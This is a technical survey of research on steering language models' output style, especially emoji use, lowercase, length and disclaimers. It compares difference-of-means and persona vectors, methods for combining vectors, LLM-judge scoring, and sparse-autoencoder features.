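More elaborate ways of finding the direction worked almost no better than subtracting two averages. Lowercase was again among the easiest requests to steer. Someone who can edit the prompt has little reason to replace a written request with one of these vectors, though using both may help a little.

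### The cost in quality

A model can obey a format and still answer badly. To measure answer quality, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each prompt would contain, and mark the answers against them. They didn't show GPT-4o the format request during marking. On average, steering without a written request lowered the scores slightly, about as much as writing the request did.

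The scores of some individual answers fell much further. When steered toward capitals, Phi-3 wrote a list about a film villain that kept repeating the same two sentences about her redemption, and the score fell from 1 to 0.4. Another steered answer listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies, and its score fell from 0.8 to 0. GPT-2's predictability check can catch repetition but not a wrong list of colonies.

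Heyman and Vandeputte had another language model judge coherence in their rerun. On a 100-point scale, steering lowered coherence by about 6 points each for Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma, and by less than 1 point for each of the other two models. Written requests lowered it at least as much in all four models. This comparison makes steering look better than it is, because the models followed written requests far more often, and following a strange format probably accounts for some of the lost coherence.

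### Length as a matter of degree

An answer is either all lowercase or it isn't, but it can be short to any degree. For length, Stolfo and colleagues appended phrases such as "Be concise" to 50 questions, took the usual difference, and set the strength by hand. They show what happened when Phi-3 had to write a film plot involving dreams, fist fighting and a superpower:

| Strength c | Sentences | Words |
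|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The shortest version is still a complete plot, with a heroine, a rival and a village to save. The vector therefore seems to change how the model plans the answer, rather than just cutting the text off after 23 words.

Across 50 prompts, increasing the vector's strength also made answers shorter, and increasing the strength of a verbosity vector made them longer. The researchers then combined the conciseness vector with written limits of one to five sentences. At strength 20, it significantly improved compliance with all five limits, although it came from general requests to be brief that didn't specify a number of sentences.

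The results for length are encouraging for anyone who wants to control how many emoji a model uses. But length is easier to steer than emoji in one important respect, because a shorter answer doesn't need any particular token at any particular place.

### Endings and other requests tied to one place

IFEval's "End Checker" instruction requires the answer to finish with an exact sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?", which differs from prompt to prompt. Stolfo and colleagues found that steering without a written request didn't help with this instruction at any layer they considered, in any of the four models. They suggest that this is because the mean over many different sentences can't contain the one a given prompt needs.

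This must be only part of the reason. Cai and colleagues gave every question the same ending, "Hope this helps!", so there were no differences for averaging to blur. Every steering method they tested still scored 0% on all three models, while a written request worked.

Timing is a likely cause, as with the stray emoji in the toy model, because the push is constant but the ending should appear only after the answer is finished. The model may also follow a written request by using attention to retrieve the exact sentence from the prompt when the answer is nearly done. A steered model has no such sentence in its prompt. If so, the activation at the end of the prompt never needed to contain the ending, and averaging more activations would not recover it. Neither study tested these explanations.

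A request to "use emojis" falls between lowercase and a fixed ending such as "Hope this helps!". It should be easier to steer than a fixed ending because it applies to the whole answer and leaves the choice of emoji free. "End every paragraph with 🙂" is much closer to a fixed ending, and these results suggest that a constant vector would work badly for it.

### From chatbots back to base models

Companies make chatbots by taking a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and training it to follow instructions. If that training created the directions that represent requests from scratch, adding the vectors to the base model should have little effect.

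Stolfo and colleagues took format vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions. Both base models followed the format more often, with and without a written request. In the 2B model, the tuned model's vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model's activations. A conciseness vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers.

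The base model's layers evidently respond to these directions already. Tuning may mainly teach the model to move its activations along them when given a request, which would explain why the tuned model supplies cleaner examples. The transfer is less surprising than it sounds because the two versions share most of what they learned. The experiment doesn't show that vectors would transfer between unrelated models.

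### A switch in the chat template

Style sometimes changes without a request. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested whether the chat template, the markers that chat software puts around messages, contributes to disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Maczan gave eight small tuned models questions that invite a model to describe itself, with and without the template, and had Claude Opus 4.8 label the answers. Disclaimers appeared in 53% of answers with the template and 36% without it. Removing the template also raised the rate of claims of experience, such as "I feel", from 1% to 15%.

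For three of the models, Maczan then computed a difference of means at the middle layer between activations when the model was disclaiming and when it wasn't. He added or subtracted this vector at every generated token:

| Model | No template | No template, vector added | Template | Template, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 25% |
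| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

Adding the vector raised disclaimers to at least the level that the template produces. The useful range of strengths was narrow. All the results in the table use strength 2, at which fewer than 1% of answers were broken. At strength 3, 15% of answers were broken and adding the vector was already less effective. At strength 6, every answer was broken.

Maczan concludes that the template acts like a fixed vector added to the activations, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. His vector comes from comparing answers with and without disclaimers, so it represents the result of the switch and might produce that result through a different mechanism from the template. A more direct test would derive a vector from the template itself and subtract it from activations that the template has shifted.

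The disclaimer vector also reproduces only one of the template's two effects. The template encourages disclaimers and suppresses "I feel", but subtracting the vector mostly left the rate of "I feel" unchanged. The directions for the two ways of speaking have cosine similarities of only 0.17 to 0.44.

As a control, Maczan replaced the vector with a random one of the same length. This had little effect on Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's disclaimers by 25 percentage points, whereas subtracting the real vector had lowered them by only 10. A fall in Qwen's disclaimers is therefore almost no evidence of what this particular direction does. The rise when he added the vector is much better evidence, because the random vector lowered disclaimers.

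### Whether the model uses the direction

A request vector measures how a request, such as one for lowercase, shifts the model's activations, so by construction the request moves them along u on average. Even if adding the vector makes the model write in lowercase, we still need evidence that later layers depend on this shift when they follow a written request.

The results for letter case are fairly good evidence that the later layers can turn the lowercase vector into lowercase text. Almost any large disturbance can change how often a model adds a disclaimer, but a random one is very unlikely to produce a coherent answer without a single capital letter. The results don't show that every part of the vector matters, or that this is the only direction that would work.

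Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this objection mathematically. For a small enough strength,

logits after steering ≈ logits before + c·J·v

where the matrix J records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If some other vector w has no effect on the logits, so that J·w = 0, then J·(v + w) = J·v, and v and v + w steer identically. Suppose the toy model had a third number that affected neither token's score. The vectors (3,0,0) and (3,0,5) would then produce the same text. A real request could easily change such a number, for instance by making the prompt longer, and the difference of means would include it.

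The argument holds for a given prompt and position, but J varies with both. A vector that has no effect at one token may have an effect at another, so far fewer vectors are interchangeable across a whole answer than at a single token.

Their experiments are less convincing. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, and the scores from automatic classifiers barely changed. This shows that steering tolerates some noise, but a vector of length 1 may be tiny compared with the original steering vector. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from another method. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) but gave similar scores, which could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment.

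Heyman and Vandeputte ask whether steering resembles what a written request does inside the model. They took answers that a model had written under an instruction, ran them through the model again without the instruction, and compared the activations from the two runs at each token. An instruction to flatter the user had a strong effect at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could continue in different directions, but a weak effect at many other tokens. Other instructions about character gave similar results.

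This counts against calibrated strength as an imitation of a request, since calibration gives every position the same value along u. Later layers can partly correct for this by passing the vector on more strongly at some positions than at others. In an experiment on flattery rather than emoji, a constant vector added at layer 16 of a small Llama model had an effect at layer 26 that had begun to resemble the uneven pattern the written instruction produces.

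They also trained a system to imitate written instructions by adding a single direction with a different strength at each token. For several of IFEval's format instructions, training barely brought the activations closer to those that the written instruction produces. A single direction seems too simple to describe those requests, even when it is enough to change the output.

A model may represent a feature even when a vector for it fails to steer the output. At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where Billa's steering had no effect, the activations still contained information about the factual answers. The same may be true of the failures with JSON and titles, since both requests formed clear clusters in Phi-3.

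The most informative test would remove the direction instead of adding it. A researcher would leave "answer in lowercase" in the prompt, set each activation's value along u to its usual level without the request, and see whether the capitals come back. Stolfo and colleagues only added their format vectors, so their results don't show whether the written request depends on those vectors. The same test would be easy to run for "use emojis". The test would have to cover every position in the answer as well as the end of the prompt, because the model can attend to the request again at each new token.

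## A test of 36 writing preferences, emoji among them

The most direct test of an emoji vector so far is in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences, including emoji use, and tried them on two small open chatbots, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The emoji vector worked very well on Qwen but not on Llama.

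The preferences come from PLUME, a benchmark for personalized writing. A model summarizes documents or writes emails for imaginary users, each with a fixed set of preferences. One set, for emails about research papers, includes emoji, long flowing sentences, an inquisitive style and conditional expressions such as "if this, then that". In the original benchmark, the model has to infer these preferences from samples of the user's writing. Subbiah and colleagues skipped that step and tested whether vectors can impose preferences the researchers already know.

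### Building a vector from the model's own answers

The recipe comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced "persona vectors" in 2025 to control character traits such as malice and sycophancy (excessive agreeableness). It needs only a short description of the trait. For emoji, the description is "use emojis in the response". There are four steps:

1. A capable model, in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and a set of everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
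2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Answers to the encouraging instructions stay only if they score above 50, and answers to the discouraging ones only if they score below 50.
4. The researchers take the difference of means between the two groups, averaging over every token of the remaining answers.

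*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version used five pairs of instructions and 20 questions, or 200 answers per trait. Subbiah and colleagues generated 5,000 answers per preference before filtering.

The method combines the labelled-text and request approaches. An instruction produces the style, as in Stolfo's experiments, but the vector comes from the text the model then writes. Both groups answer similar questions, so the topic should mostly cancel out. The filter drops answers in which the model ignored its instruction, but it doesn't remove the instruction's side effects. For example, if the judge checks only for emoji, any added cheerfulness will also end up in the vector.

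### Choosing a layer and a strength

Each vector needed its own layer and strength. Subbiah and colleagues tried layers 16 and 20 with whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 on five questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for the trait and, from 0 to 100, for coherence. The researchers picked the combination with the highest average trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. For example, if strength 3 scored 70 for emoji with a coherence of 85, and strength 4 scored 95 with a coherence of 60, they would choose strength 3. They then tried strengths close to the chosen one in steps of 0.1, and stopped early if any setting reached 90 for the trait with acceptable coherence.

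Earlier studies with this judge usually accepted a coherence score of 50. A strict floor makes sense because more familiar tests can fail to detect a loss of coherence. Izawa and colleagues steered the same two models toward six character traits and found that coherence collapsed sooner for unusual behaviour than for neutral behaviour. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent.

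Izawa and colleagues suspect that adding a vector to the residual stream also amplifies things unrelated to the trait. They produced the persona with much less loss of coherence by steering just three of each model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. They tested only character traits, so whether the same heads affect emoji is an open question.

The choice of layers weakens the emoji test. Chen's group had searched every fourth layer and found that layer 20 on Qwen and layer 16 on Llama worked best for most character traits. Steering for formatting might work better at other layers, so a poor result at layers 16 and 20 is weak evidence that Llama has no usable direction for emoji. Also, with about 20 settings compared on only five questions, the best one could have come out ahead partly by luck.

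### Which preferences steered well

Subbiah and colleagues first tested each vector on the kind of question they had used to build it, with the same judge. This is the most favourable setting. Six preferences ranked among the ten best on both models, and another six ranked among the ten worst on both:

| Top ten on both models | Bottom ten on both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
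| Formal tone | Conditional expressions |
| Informal tone | Question-and-answer structure |
| Rhetorical questions | Third-person perspective |
| Capitals for emphasis | Style of a tweet |

Emoji are in neither column because the results differed between the two models. The paper plots the emoji scores without printing the numbers, but its text gives emoji as the example of a trait that works very well on Qwen and not on Llama. Onomatopoeia (words such as "buzz" that imitate a sound) showed the reverse pattern. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often wrote sensible text without the trait.

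The limit on strength could partly explain Llama's failures. The same strength setting produces a different push in each model because their vectors differ so much in length. The researchers fixed one setting at twice the average vector length, which suggests that a typical vector at layer 20 was about 29 units long in Qwen and 4 in Llama. The models' activations also differ in size, so these lengths don't show which model got the larger push relative to its activations. But if the search for Llama's emoji vector ended near a strength of 5 while the output was still more coherent than it needed to be, a stronger push might have worked.

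Another study of the same Llama model gives some support for this. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used nearly the same method for 50 behaviours, at layer 15 and with strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, instead benefited from stronger steering. Emoji could belong to that minority, though Bas and Novak don't report a result for them.

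A second possibility is that the two models differ in how likely they are to use emoji without steering. If Qwen already writes an occasional emoji in answer to everyday questions and Llama almost never does, the same amount of steering would produce emoji only in Qwen. Counting emoji in unsteered answers would be an easy way to test this.

### Does it matter how widely a style spreads?

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works well for styles that are common in language models' output and affect the whole text. They think it works less well for unconventional devices that matter only at particular points, such as rhyme, which matters most at the ends of lines.

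The part about spread fits their results only loosely. Capitals for emphasis and rhetorical questions steered well, even though their definition of the former asks the model to capitalize only some words and an answer needs only a few rhetorical questions. The model steered badly toward screenplays and a third-person perspective, which run through the whole text. The part about common styles fits better, since chatbots use bullets, steps and a formal tone constantly, and seldom rhyme or write screenplays unless someone asks. Capitals for emphasis are an exception, because they steered well although chatbots don't use them much either.

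The preferences also differ in how much one part of the text has to fit another. A model can capitalize a word without planning ahead, and it can start a bullet point at almost any new line. But a rhyme has to match an earlier word, a conditional needs a second half that follows from the first, and a question-and-answer structure has to alternate between the two. A constant vector can make each part more likely, but it carries no information about what the other part was. This explanation is a conjecture from the ranking, and it doesn't account for the third-person perspective. If it is roughly right, emoji should be fairly easy to steer, because an emoji can follow almost any sentence and needs no matching part. The Qwen result fits this prediction, but the Llama result doesn't.

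Results for capital letters differ between studies, which is a reason not to read too much into any single ranking. Stolfo and Subbiah both steered models toward capitals successfully, but Bas and Novak found that steering often scored below a written instruction for capitals, though it worked well for double spacing. Some of the difference may be because Bas and Novak steered too strongly. Across all the behaviours they tested, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 with written instructions, so many of their steered outputs would have fallen below Subbiah's minimum of 75.

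Bas and Novak also tested whether the examples alone could predict how well steering would work. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had essentially no correlation with steering success (−0.045). Emoji answers and plain answers may therefore look very different inside a model and still give a poor vector. More examples did help in the case they show, a vegan persona. Vectors from larger datasets could be used at greater strengths there.

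### Activations from before and after the emoji

Averaging over the whole answer might also have weakened the emoji vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested where activations should come from, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The targets were emoji, six styles such as happy and flattering, 11 subjects such as cats and coffee, refusing to answer, and talking nonsense.

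For emoji, one type of source text was an instruction to answer in an emoji-heavy style, followed by a question about calming evening habits. Another added an answer with an emoji after each suggestion. The last kept only that answer. The researchers took activations either from the final token or as an average over all tokens, and searched over layers and strengths in every case. A steered answer counted as a success if a judge found the target in it and the text was still readable. Averaged over the three models and the four kinds of target, the success rates were:

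| Source text | Final token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The texts made up entirely of the desired behaviour gave the weakest vectors. Ye and colleagues argue that the useful information is in activations from just before the model produces the behaviour, and that later activations mostly reflect that it has already happened. They checked this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the task ends once the answer is given. Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it. The same problem applies to pairs of texts that differ only in their emoji.

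The results for style don't strongly support blaming the persona recipe's averaging for the failure on Llama. The recipe averages over the answer with the instruction still in front of it, so its nearest equivalent in the table is probably the average over instruction, question and answer. For the seven styles on Gemma, difference-of-means vectors from that source succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the final token of the instruction and question, and 67% for the average over an answer alone. A plausible reason, which Ye and colleagues give, is that a style continues throughout an answer. Many positions in the middle of a cheerful answer therefore also come just before more cheerful text. These percentages use the best layer and strength for each vector, which makes every vector look better, and the paper has no separate score for emoji.

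Ye and colleagues also propose a better way to build the vectors. They give the model an instruction, three example answers and a new question whose answer stops just before the target would appear. They record the activation there and subtract the activation for the same unfinished answer without the instruction and examples. They then average these differences into a vector. Compared with using ordinary contrasting examples, this method raised the success rate from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama, from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma and from 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen.

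For emoji, this would mean recording the activation where an emoji is likely to come next. That vector would be closer to a token vector than the one Subbiah and colleagues built, but it would still have the same strength at every position.

### From short questions to emails and summaries

A vector is more useful if it works on tasks unlike the ones that produced it. Subbiah and colleagues therefore tested their vectors on PLUME, with 125 summaries and 100 emails, using the layers and strengths they had tuned on short questions.

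Many preferences became much weaker, more so in summaries than in emails, which the researchers attribute to summaries being impersonal. Second-person narration and the use of headers and subheaders transferred poorly on both models. Tweet style became much stronger on both, although it had been one of the worst preferences on short questions. This may be partly because it is natural to summarize a forum post as a tweet, whereas a tweet about the benefits of exercise has to leave out most of the answer.

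PLUME includes emoji only in the emails about research papers, so we can infer little about emoji from the larger losses on summaries. With 25 examples per source, the emoji result presumably comes from 25 emails per model. The paper again shows the individual emoji result only in a chart.

The judge changed along with the task, which makes the losses hard to interpret. On short questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored traits from 0 to 100. On PLUME, GPT-4o scored them from −2 to 2 with a different prompt. An email with one emoji at the end could get a high score from one judge and a low score from the other, and the difference would look like a failure of transfer. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on both the task and the judge, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

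### Combining vectors

People usually have more than one preference about a text. The user who likes emoji in emails, for example, also wants long sentences and an inquisitive style. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of applying two vectors, v₁ and v₂, with strengths c₁ and c₂ that were tuned separately for each vector. Let u₁ and u₂ be the same vectors scaled to length 1.

- *Orthogonalized.* Remove from the second vector whatever lies along the first, then add both: c₁v₁ + c₂(v₂ − (v₂·u₁)u₁).
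- *Different layers.* Add each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. If both have the same best layer, move the second one down a layer.
- *Tuned mean.* Add the average of the two scaled vectors: (c₁v₁ + c₂v₂)/2.
- *Unit norm.* Ignore the tuned strengths and add α(u₁ + u₂)/2, with one α for all pairs at a given layer.

Orthogonalizing is meant for vectors that overlap. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, the first promoting emoji and the second warm wording. The emoji vector is (3,0), and the warmth vector is (3,4) because warm texts tend to contain emoji. Adding them gives (6,4), which doubles the push toward emoji. Removing the overlap from the warmth vector leaves (0,4), so the total is (3,4). Removing it from the emoji vector instead gives a total of about (4.9, 2.6), so the result depends on the order in which the vectors are orthogonalized.

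The researchers tested pairs on the short questions with the original judge:

| Model and method | Average trait score | Change from a single vector | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, orthogonalized | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
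| Llama, orthogonalized | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, different layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, unit norm, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, unit norm, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

On Qwen, even the best method scored 20 points lower on trait expression than a single vector, a drop of about a quarter, and its coherence of 76 was barely above the minimum. Llama lost less with orthogonalized vectors, but its coherence was only 56. One trait in a pair also tended to dominate. With the unit-norm method at layer 20, the two traits averaged 63.0 and 49.7 on Qwen, and 55.8 and 42.6 on Llama.

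When two preferences have different best layers, orthogonalizing and the tuned mean both work the same way as the different-layers method, so the gaps between these three rows come only from pairs that have the same best layer.

Conflict between the vectors doesn't explain all of these losses. The unit-norm method sets α to twice the average vector length at the layer, so with two traits each vector gets roughly the push it would have at strength 1, and with four traits about half that. Many vectors may have been tuned to a much higher strength when used alone, since the search went up to 5. This dilution would lower trait expression even if the vectors didn't interfere with each other. It would also explain why coherence rose as the researchers added more vectors this way. Because of that rise, they suggested increasing α with the number of traits. Orthogonalizing keeps the tuned strengths,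 but the combined push may then be too large, leaving the text too incoherent to express the traits well.

With four vectors on PLUME, most methods produced no trait expression or a negative score. The unit-norm method at layer 20 gave the best balance on Qwen, and the tuned mean gave the best balance on Llama. The set that contains emoji also contains conditional expressions, which steered badly even on their own, so a low average for that set wouldn't show that emoji had failed.

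Other researchers are more optimistic about combining vectors. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) calls earlier results mixed, including Stolfo's on pairs of instructions, but reports that simply adding vectors works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. Its three attributes were language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests, which have less in common than an informal tone and emoji. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes similar success with ten personality vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of personality. *PERSONA* (2026) adjusts the strengths of such vectors to the situation and sets them near zero for general knowledge questions, where personality hardly matters.

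Overlap in the examples may be harder to fix than overlap in the vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that orthogonalizing the vectors reduces interference but does not eliminate it. Its hardest case was warmth and sycophancy, probably because some examples of one trait also showed the other. Emoji and warmth would very likely have the same problem. Examples of emoji in dry, factual text would help more than adjusting the finished vectors.

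### Judges and counts

In Subbiah's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini selected the examples, the layer and the strength, and assigned the final scores on short questions. If it applied an unusual standard for what counts as using emoji, the error would affect every stage and the results would still look consistent. Chen's group checked this judge against people for malice, sycophancy and hallucination, but not for emoji. Agreement on one trait doesn't guarantee agreement on another, as Diallo and colleagues found with disgust and surprise.

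The success rates in Ye's results depended heavily on the judge. The main judge, Qwen2.5-14B, agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 outputs, and on 84% of those about style. When Gemma-3-27B scored all the outputs again by the same criterion, Llama's success rate rose from 12% to 59% with vectors from answers alone, and from 34% to 88% with vectors from an instruction and an unfinished answer. Answers alone still ranked as the worst source on every model under the second judge, so comparisons between sources are more reliable than the percentages.

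Neither study counted emoji. A count would measure short questions and emails on the same scale, so a change of judge could no longer explain a difference between the two tasks. It would also show whether the vectors for an informal tone or the style of a tweet also add emoji.

A raw total isn't enough, because a vector that makes the model write nothing but emoji would get the highest count, whereas Ye's judge is instructed to reject such output. It would be better to report the share of answers with at least one emoji, the number of emoji per hundred words, and how many come at the end of a sentence or list item. Those figures would make Llama's poor result much easier to interpret, since a low average score from a judge could mean that the vector almost never produced an emoji, or that it produced plenty in a few answers and none in the rest.

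## Emoji features found by sparse autoencoders

To make each of the vectors described so far, a researcher first picks a style and collects examples of it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such examples because it breaks a model's activations down into thousands of directions, and researchers work out afterward, as best they can, what each direction means. A few of these directions seem to relate to emoji.

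### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder reads an activation x from one layer of a language model and gives each of the autoencoder's features a number z, which is zero for most features most of the time. The decoder stores a direction d for each feature and uses the numbers to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

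where b is a fixed offset. There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers.

Training adjusts both halves to make a loss as small as possible. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a common version:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with z above zero)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second adds a fixed penalty, λ, for every active feature. Suppose the activation is (3,4) and the decoder has the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 3·(1,0) + 4·(0,1), with a penalty of 2λ, or as 5·(0.6,0.8), with a penalty of λ. Training favors the version with the smaller penalty. Patterns that recur across millions of activations therefore tend to get their own directions, and researchers hope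 people will recognize many of these patterns.

Each feature has an input side, which determines when it is active, and an output direction d. To steer with a feature, researchers can add c·d to the activations, as with any other steering vector. They can also clamp it, which means fixing its z at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which works out to

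h' = h + (α − z)·d

The push is therefore weaker where the feature is already active, much like Stolfo's calibrated strength.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss does not measure what the language model writes next, so a feature can reliably indicate that a text is about emoji even if activating it does not make the model write them.

### Two emoji features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has pages for two emoji features, one in Llama-3.1-8B and one in GPT-2 Small. Language models wrote each feature's label from examples of text that activates it. Each page also lists the tokens that score highest when the site applies the unembedding to the feature's output direction.

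| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | GPT-2, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | references to emojis and their usage | emojis |
| Share of tokens that activate it | 0.009% | 0.026% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | etti, ラス, rieve, 表情, kün | oji, emoji, a two-byte fragment, glyph, acters |
| Highest score | 0.17 | 1.19 |

The Llama feature has two further labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the activating text as discussion of how people use emoji or how software implements them, and GPT-5 mentioned smiley faces and emoji-related interface features. All three labels suggest that the feature responds to writing *about* emoji. The tokens it promotes are unrelated to emoji, except for 表情, which means "facial expression" in Chinese and is part of the Chinese word for emoji.

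The GPT-2 feature is easier to interpret. According to Neuronpedia, it also promotes "Unicode", "icons" and "cursor", so strengthening it might make GPT-2 discuss emoji. The only complete symbol among its top ten tokens is ◼, a black square that some software displays as an emoji. The two-byte fragment, A5 9E, can complete either the pancake emoji 🥞 or 神, a common Chinese and Japanese character for "god".

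Neither list shows a feature that makes a model write emoji, but this doesn't rule one out, because such readings are often unreliable before the later layers. Finding out would require steering with the features and counting the emoji in the model's output.

### Scoring features by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines separate scores for what a feature detects in the input and what it causes in the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's output direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among those 20. A high input score means the feature responds to the tokens it appears to promote.

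The output score requires an experiment. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly amplify the feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest as the next token and compute

P = (1 − r/V)·p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. With a vocabulary as large as Gemma 2's, the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that the token gains.

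Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between mostly scored low on both.

A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near 0. Amplifying it did little at first, then made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

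Some features that scored high on both were awkward to steer with. One had "contact" as its top token but made the model write "lenses", because it promoted words that often accompany "contact". The GPT-2 emoji feature might similarly make the model write "keyboard", as if "emoji" had come just before.

The output score measures whether a feature promotes the tokens that the unembedding lists, even if those tokens are unrelated to the feature's label. A high score for the Llama emoji feature could therefore mean only that it makes the model write "etti". A better test for emoji would replace the 20 tokens with a list of emoji and the byte fragments that begin them.

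### A stress test on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested autoencoders from the same collection as the Llama emoji feature to see whether Anthropic's demonstrations of feature steering on an earlier Claude model would carry over to an open model.

A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Setting the feature to strength 2 changed Llama's usual continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. At strength −2, coffee disappeared from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

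The most encouraging evidence that the emoji feature could produce emoji comes from a layer-16 feature labelled "references to lists and list-making processes". Its label describes talk about lists, just as the emoji label describes talk about emoji, but at strength 15 it turned a description of photosynthesis into a labelled list, which also contained the word "list" twice. A feature labelled "references to" something may therefore also produce the thing itself.

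Other features did not live up to their labels:

| Label | What happened |
|---|---|
| references to coffee | The feature was active on "coff", including in "coffin". At −20, the model replaced "coffin" with words such as "casket". |
| mentions of tennis and related terms | The favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis at strength 2. |
| references to the effects of coffee on health | The favorite drink was coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6. At 8, the grammar began to fail. |
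| references to pigeons and airborne topics | Asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10. |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering depends too much on the feature, layer and strength to be a reliable safety control. They show individual examples and don't estimate how often features fail. They also fixed the random seed, so each result is a single draw from the model's probabilities. The tennis feature may have raised the odds of "tennis" at strength 1 without making it the most likely answer, which reporting the probabilities would have shown. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the pigeon feature, because steering with it produced the same wrong bird at three strengths.

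More than 150 features across Llama's 32 layers had "coffee" in the label, five of them in layer 18. Words chosen to match one of those five labels often activated the other features more strongly, which makes it hard to pick a feature by its label. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the strongest statistical association with a behavior aren't always the best ones for steering toward it. Features that point in similar directions can work about as well. Emoji could also be spread over several features, so if steering with one of them failed, that wouldn't show that the autoencoder had no features for emoji.

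### Features that name an emotion

Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, searched for features by their effects on a larger scale. They looked for "naming-gates", features that make a model write the word for an emotion, in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a list of 27 emotions from psychology and three filters, starting with the cheapest:

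1. Apply the unembedding to all 131,072 features and find those that promote words for the emotion.
2. Have a language model rate how well each candidate's top tokens fit the emotion.
3. Steer the model with the best candidates while it writes a scene, and have five other language models judge which emotion the scene expresses.

The search for a confusion feature shows why the researchers started with the output. They had earlier picked a Llama feature that was especially active on scenes of confusion, but steering with it produced no such scenes in seven attempts. Its top tokens were "street", "city" and "sidewalk", so it probably responded to the places where people get lost. They found another feature by scanning the output directions, with top tokens such as "clarify" and "misconception". The judges recognized confusion in all three scenes produced by steering with it.

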